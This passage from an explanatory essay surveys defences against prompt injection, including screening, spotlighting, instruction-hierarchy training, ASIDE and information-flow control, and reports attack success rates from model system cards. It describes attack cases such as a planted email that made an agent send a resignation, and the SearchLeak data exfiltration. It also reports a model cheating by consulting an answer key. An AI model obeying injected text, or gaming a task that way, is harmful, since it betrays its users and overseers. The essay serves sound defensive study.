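This is good evidence that ordinary text can change both a model's internal activity and its behaviour, but it is still uncertain whether one causes the other. When the researchers steered Gemma towards desperation, misbehaviour fell by 4 percentage points, about as much as when they steered it in a random direction. They point out that their steering was weak, and other research suggests that Gemma's choices depend less on such internal states than those of most models. A model might also look at the answer key without being frustrated,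 because it has run out of ideas and the user insists that there is a better answer.

The experiment also provides little evidence about emotional documents, because Gemma was reacting to criticism of its own work. Conversations with a user in crisis activated desperation more than any of the rejections did, but the researchers didn't test whether Gemma broke more rules afterwards.

### Representing an emotion and having one

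Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results don't show that Claude feels anything. They describe what they call "functional emotions", which are patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on representations of emotion concepts. Soligo and colleagues likewise write that their evidence can't settle whether Gemma's replies reflect coherent internal states, role-play or patterns learned from human writing.

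Some critics think even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that human emotions reorganise how a person thinks, for example by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions. In their view, Claude has only learned concepts of emotions, which influence its output as any other feature of the context would.

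They describe the directions as learned concepts, which fits the finding that the same directions represent the emotions of Claude, the user and characters in stories. They also state that emotional representations don't narrow a model's attention, but Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments weren't designed to test this. A model's attention weights change with every input, so researchers could settle this by steering a model towards fear and measuring where its attention goes.

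## Limiting what untrusted text can do

Developers have designed most of their defences to stop planted instructions. They can remove a document before the model reads it, mark it as data, change how the model treats it, or limit what an agent does afterwards. False facts, emotional wording and text that weakens refusals get past most of these defences because they can affect the model without giving it an instruction.

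### Screening documents

A screening program checks each document before it enters the context and removes or flags anything that looks like an injection. The simplest programs search for known phrases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, advises developers to be wary of this method because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

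Other programs use classifiers, which learn from examples of attacks and don't need an exact match. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which classifiers caught known attacks better than phrase lists but performed much worse on new variations.

The SearchInject filter wrongly removed only about 0.6% of clean results, but screening can interfere far more with an agent's work. In the AgentDyn tests, two filters made GPT-4o fail at least 90% of the tasks, which required it to follow some instructions from outside text.

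### Marking retrieved text as data

A developer can also keep a document and tell the model where it begins and ends. The software puts tags around the text or repeats a mark throughout it, and the developer explains in the rules that anything marked this way is material to work on. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting and uses it alongside a screening tool named Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A page's own markup may help similarly, since models in the web survey followed fewer hidden instructions in HTML than in plain text.

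Marking removes no text, so it can't delete a fact that the user needs. But it works only if the model gives the mark enough weight, and Ye and colleagues found that user messages relabeled as tool output still registered mainly as user text. Some developers also repeat their rules after the user's message. Ahmed and colleagues write that this helps a little against users who try to override the rules, but does not address instructions in retrieved documents.

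Ahmed and colleagues tested marking together with two other measures. Their software screened the user's message, labeled retrieved documents by source, and checked the answer before the user saw it. Across GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, this cut the average attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%. The best single-stage defense they tested left it at 38.6%. The models are old, and the 11.3% figure is for all three measures together, so it doesn't show what marking achieves alone.

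The software also wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. The web survey found known types of hidden instruction on only about eight pages per million, so a filter with the same error rate would block about 48,000 harmless pages per million to stop at most eight that contain them. A company might accept this error rate for mail from strangers, which attackers are more likely to use, but probably not for web search.

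### Training models on the instruction hierarchy

Developers can make a model more likely to respect the marks by training it on many conversations in which lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, and rewarding it for following the instruction. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues introduced this method and showed that it improves resistance.

OpenAI trains the agent in Atlas, its web browser, to resist prompt injections, and repeats the training as it finds new attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a model that OpenAI trained to look for injections that work so that the agent can be trained against them. In one example, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The post doesn't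 give the attacks' success rates before and after the training, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

In Anthropic's test of browser agents with safeguards off, single injection attempts succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, and 5.9% against Claude Mythos Preview, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Training against injections probably explains some of the difference, but these models also differ in many other ways.

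Newer models aren't always better at resisting injections. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking them. It also found comparable declines in the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The main drawback of this training is that a model may learn to ignore instructions its user wants it to follow, such as a website's request to log in. Ahmed and colleagues cite early research by Perez and Ribeiro, who found that no training method of the time could remove the weakness without making models worse at following legitimate instructions.

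Text that a user pastes into the chat causes a different problem, because it arrives with the user's label. Training on roles alone can't solve this, since a model that fully respected the user label would have a reason to obey whatever the user pasted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, recommends marking pasted text when the model follows instructions inside it.

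### Encoding instructions and data differently

A more radical approach is to change how the model receives text. StruQ, a design that Ahmed and colleagues describe, partly does this by putting instructions and data in separate fields marked by special tokens. It works reliably only if the model has been trained on that format. The tokens only separate passages, so the model still receives the words in a web page in the same form as the words in a command.

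ASIDE, the 2025 design for separating instructions from data, changes the words themselves. A model converts each token into a vector before it does anything else, and ASIDE rotates that vector by 90 degrees if the token belongs to data. For each pair of numbers in the vector, the rotation is

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The old and new pairs are perpendicular, because a · (−b) + b · a = 0. The word "send" therefore has one vector in the user's request and a perpendicular one in an email, so every token carries information about its source. This could help with role confusion, in which the style of a passage influences the model more than the label at its edge.

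The ASIDE paper reports that small open models trained this way separated instructions from data much better and were no worse at ordinary tasks. The tests used fixed attacks, so they are weak evidence of how a leading model would fare against a determined attacker. Any developer can add a filter or a tag, but only the company that trains a model can build in this kind of design.

Perfectly separating instructions from data would also make the model ignore instructions in the data that the user wants it to follow, such as those on a form. So the model still has to learn when to follow such instructions, which leaves some room for an attacker.

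### Restricting what an agent may do

According to David C, screening, marking and hierarchy training all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He recommends instead treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its permissions tricks it into using them on their behalf. Since developers can't reliably prevent the trick, they should use ordinary software to limit what the model can do.

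When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's, a rule David C takes from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails a company has no right to search its files, so an assistant handling that email shouldn't be able to search them either.

Information-flow control applies a similar idea in more detail. In general it works like this:

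1. Software labels each piece of text with its source, such as "outside email".
2. Anything the model produces after reading that text receives the same label.
3. Before the agent acts, a program checks the labels against a fixed rule.
4. If the rule forbids the action, the program blocks it or asks the user.

PYMNTS describes Microsoft's FIDES as a system of this type that deterministically prevents indirect injection in agents. "Deterministically" means the same action with the same labels always gets the same result. The checking program doesn't interpret the email, so the email's wording doesn't affect the result. But the rule can have a gap, as Microsoft's list of approved image sources did when SearchLeak sent data out through Bing.

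This protection also prevents some useful work. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the amount and the account number have to come from someone else's document. A strict rule would block the payment, and a looser one would ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI's agents ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as making purchases and sending emails. But these requests protect users only if they read them, and people who see many of them may stop reading.

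OpenAI writes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult, which seems to contradict the description of FIDES, though the two are probably about different guarantees. A program can guarantee that an agent won't email a stranger, but not that it will interpret a web page correctly. A browser agent is also useful mainly because it can do almost anything its user can, so most fixed rules would make it less useful. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, and to give it specific requests instead of telling it to take "whatever action is needed".

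Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two learned checks: probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Both are part of auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An attack has to get past both, but how much the second check adds depends on how many of the same attacks they both miss. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks. Then only 1% get past both if their misses are unrelated, but 10% do if they miss exactly the same attacks.

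### What the system cards report

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 has some of the most detailed results. They come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, whose partners included AI companies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark contains 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools, or operates a computer through its screen. The attacks are designed to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or spending money. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favouring those that worked on several models.

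The table adds results from older Anthropic cards, as reported in two VentureBeat articles. Each figure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds in the number of attempts shown in the third column.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards against injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 15 | Off | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 15 | Off | 0.4% / 3.6% / 4.8% |
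| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 15 | Off | 0.6% / 4.9% / 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan | 15 | Whatever the public version includes | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | 1 | On | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 / 200 | Off | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | On | 57.1% |

Most of the other companies' models in the Gray Swan comparison had rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. Fable 5.1's remaining failures were mostly in computer use, where the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

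For the three Claude models in the Gray Swan test, "off" means that they ran without safeguards specific to injection, but with Anthropic's usual classifiers for dangerous topics. When a classifier detected something, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs and in about half of its coding runs, so its result partly reflects Opus 4.8. The substitution probably made little difference, as attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs with Opus 4.8 and 4 of 5,471 with Fable 5.1.

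The choice of attacks matters more. Competitors often tailored their attacks to the models they targeted, so those models usually do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, and it also means that Fable 5.1 faced attacks developed against other models.

A model's score can change considerably when the attacks change. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's attack success rate on a Gray Swan test as 2.0% after 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, using nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

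OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 is harder to compare because it gives a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of an attack success rate. VentureBeat also reports that OpenAI tested only connectors, which link the model to outside services, and used attacks it already knew. None of these figures covers the newest models from OpenAI or Google, or Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

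### What repetition does to a low rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. PYMNTS mentions a 1% success rate for attacks on an Anthropic model in a test with an adaptive attacker, and describes it as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

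Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, which usually isn't the case in real tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt. The table compares the observed results of repeated attempts with what the formula predicts from that rate.

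| Model | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards off | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | About 9% | 6.5% |

The observed rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. As an extreme example, suppose that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries a hundred times in a randomly chosen scenario has only a 1% chance of succeeding. Attack success against Opus 4.6 similarly varied by type of task. Attacks never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts without safeguards.

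The formula can also underestimate the danger, because attackers who adapt to a defence do better than fixed tests suggest. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failures may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

An attacker can also send one text to many people, as in Anthropic's example of a malicious email that arrives in a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, one agent would obey it on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one agent obeyed would again be about 63%. But if all the recipients use the same model, a text that works on one copy will probably work on many, so it is more likely that either no agents obey or many do.

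### Whether anyone can solve the problem completely

David C thinks prompt injection probably can't be fully remedied. SQL injection can be, by keeping a visitor's text separate from the query, but a language model only predicts the next token from everything before it, so there may never be an equivalent remedy. Two weeks later, on December 22, 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering. The comparison suggests a different reason for pessimism, which is that criminals keep finding new approaches even though people have been defending themselves against fraud for a long time.

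Reporting became more hopeful in 2026. A July headline in The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved injection in browsers, because no attack had succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. That result is much better than Opus 4.8's without safeguards, but it doesn't rule out a small risk. If 2% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about 7% of the time. In September, Anthropic still described preventing injection as one of its highest priorities.

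A very low failure rate is compatible with David C's position, which is about guarantees rather than averages. One failure in a thousand attacks hardly matters to someone summarising news articles, but even one could be expensive for a bank whose agent can transfer money, and attackers have more reason to keep trying against the bank.

The main argument for designs that limit damage is that attacks may succeed. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call, and to ask whether they could accept the result. If they couldn't, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. The article also warns that language models could repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become central to many websites but before most of those sites had defences, and companies are now adding language models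 to most kinds of software.

The argument against strict limits is that they restrict the agent on every task, while attacks are rare. As models get more resistant to injected instructions, it becomes reasonable to let agents take small, reversible actions without asking the user. Greater resistance does much less to weaken the case for asking before a large payment or a deletion, because the user can't undo the harm.

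### False facts, weakened refusals and emotion

A filter that looks for injected instructions misses a false statement, such as a wrong returns period on a web page. Marking the page as data or encoding it differently doesn't help either, because the model may still rely on what the page says. These defences also don't address a Wikipedia passage that makes a model less likely to refuse, or a hostile sentence in a patient's notes. Restricting the model's actions can prevent some of the consequences, such as a payment to a false account number, but if an assistant only writes answers, there is no action to block.

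Remedies for these effects have to act on the answer or on the evidence behind it. For false facts, Zhurekbay and colleagues found that voting among groups of passages helped every model they tried it on. Voting needs most of the passages to be true, so it suits a subject with many independent sources better than a shop with one help page. A shop would benefit more from controlling who can edit its returns policy. Mu and colleagues list access control among the protections for a RAG system's input.

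Fewer researchers have tested remedies for weakened refusals. Reminding search agents to consider safety usually reversed only part of the weakening, and training them with *COMPASS* reversed some of it. A developer could also have a separate model check the finished answer, whatever the retrieved passages contained. The judges in the refusal studies did essentially this, and their disagreements show how much such a check might miss.

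Longer reasoning partly reduced the effect of emotional wording in hostile patient notes, and rewriting the notes neutrally helped less. Relaxation exercises lowered GPT-4's anxiety score, but that doesn't show that they would improve its advice. When users are upset, a clarifying question may work better than any filter, as it did for clients who had misstated their preferences in the investment advice study.
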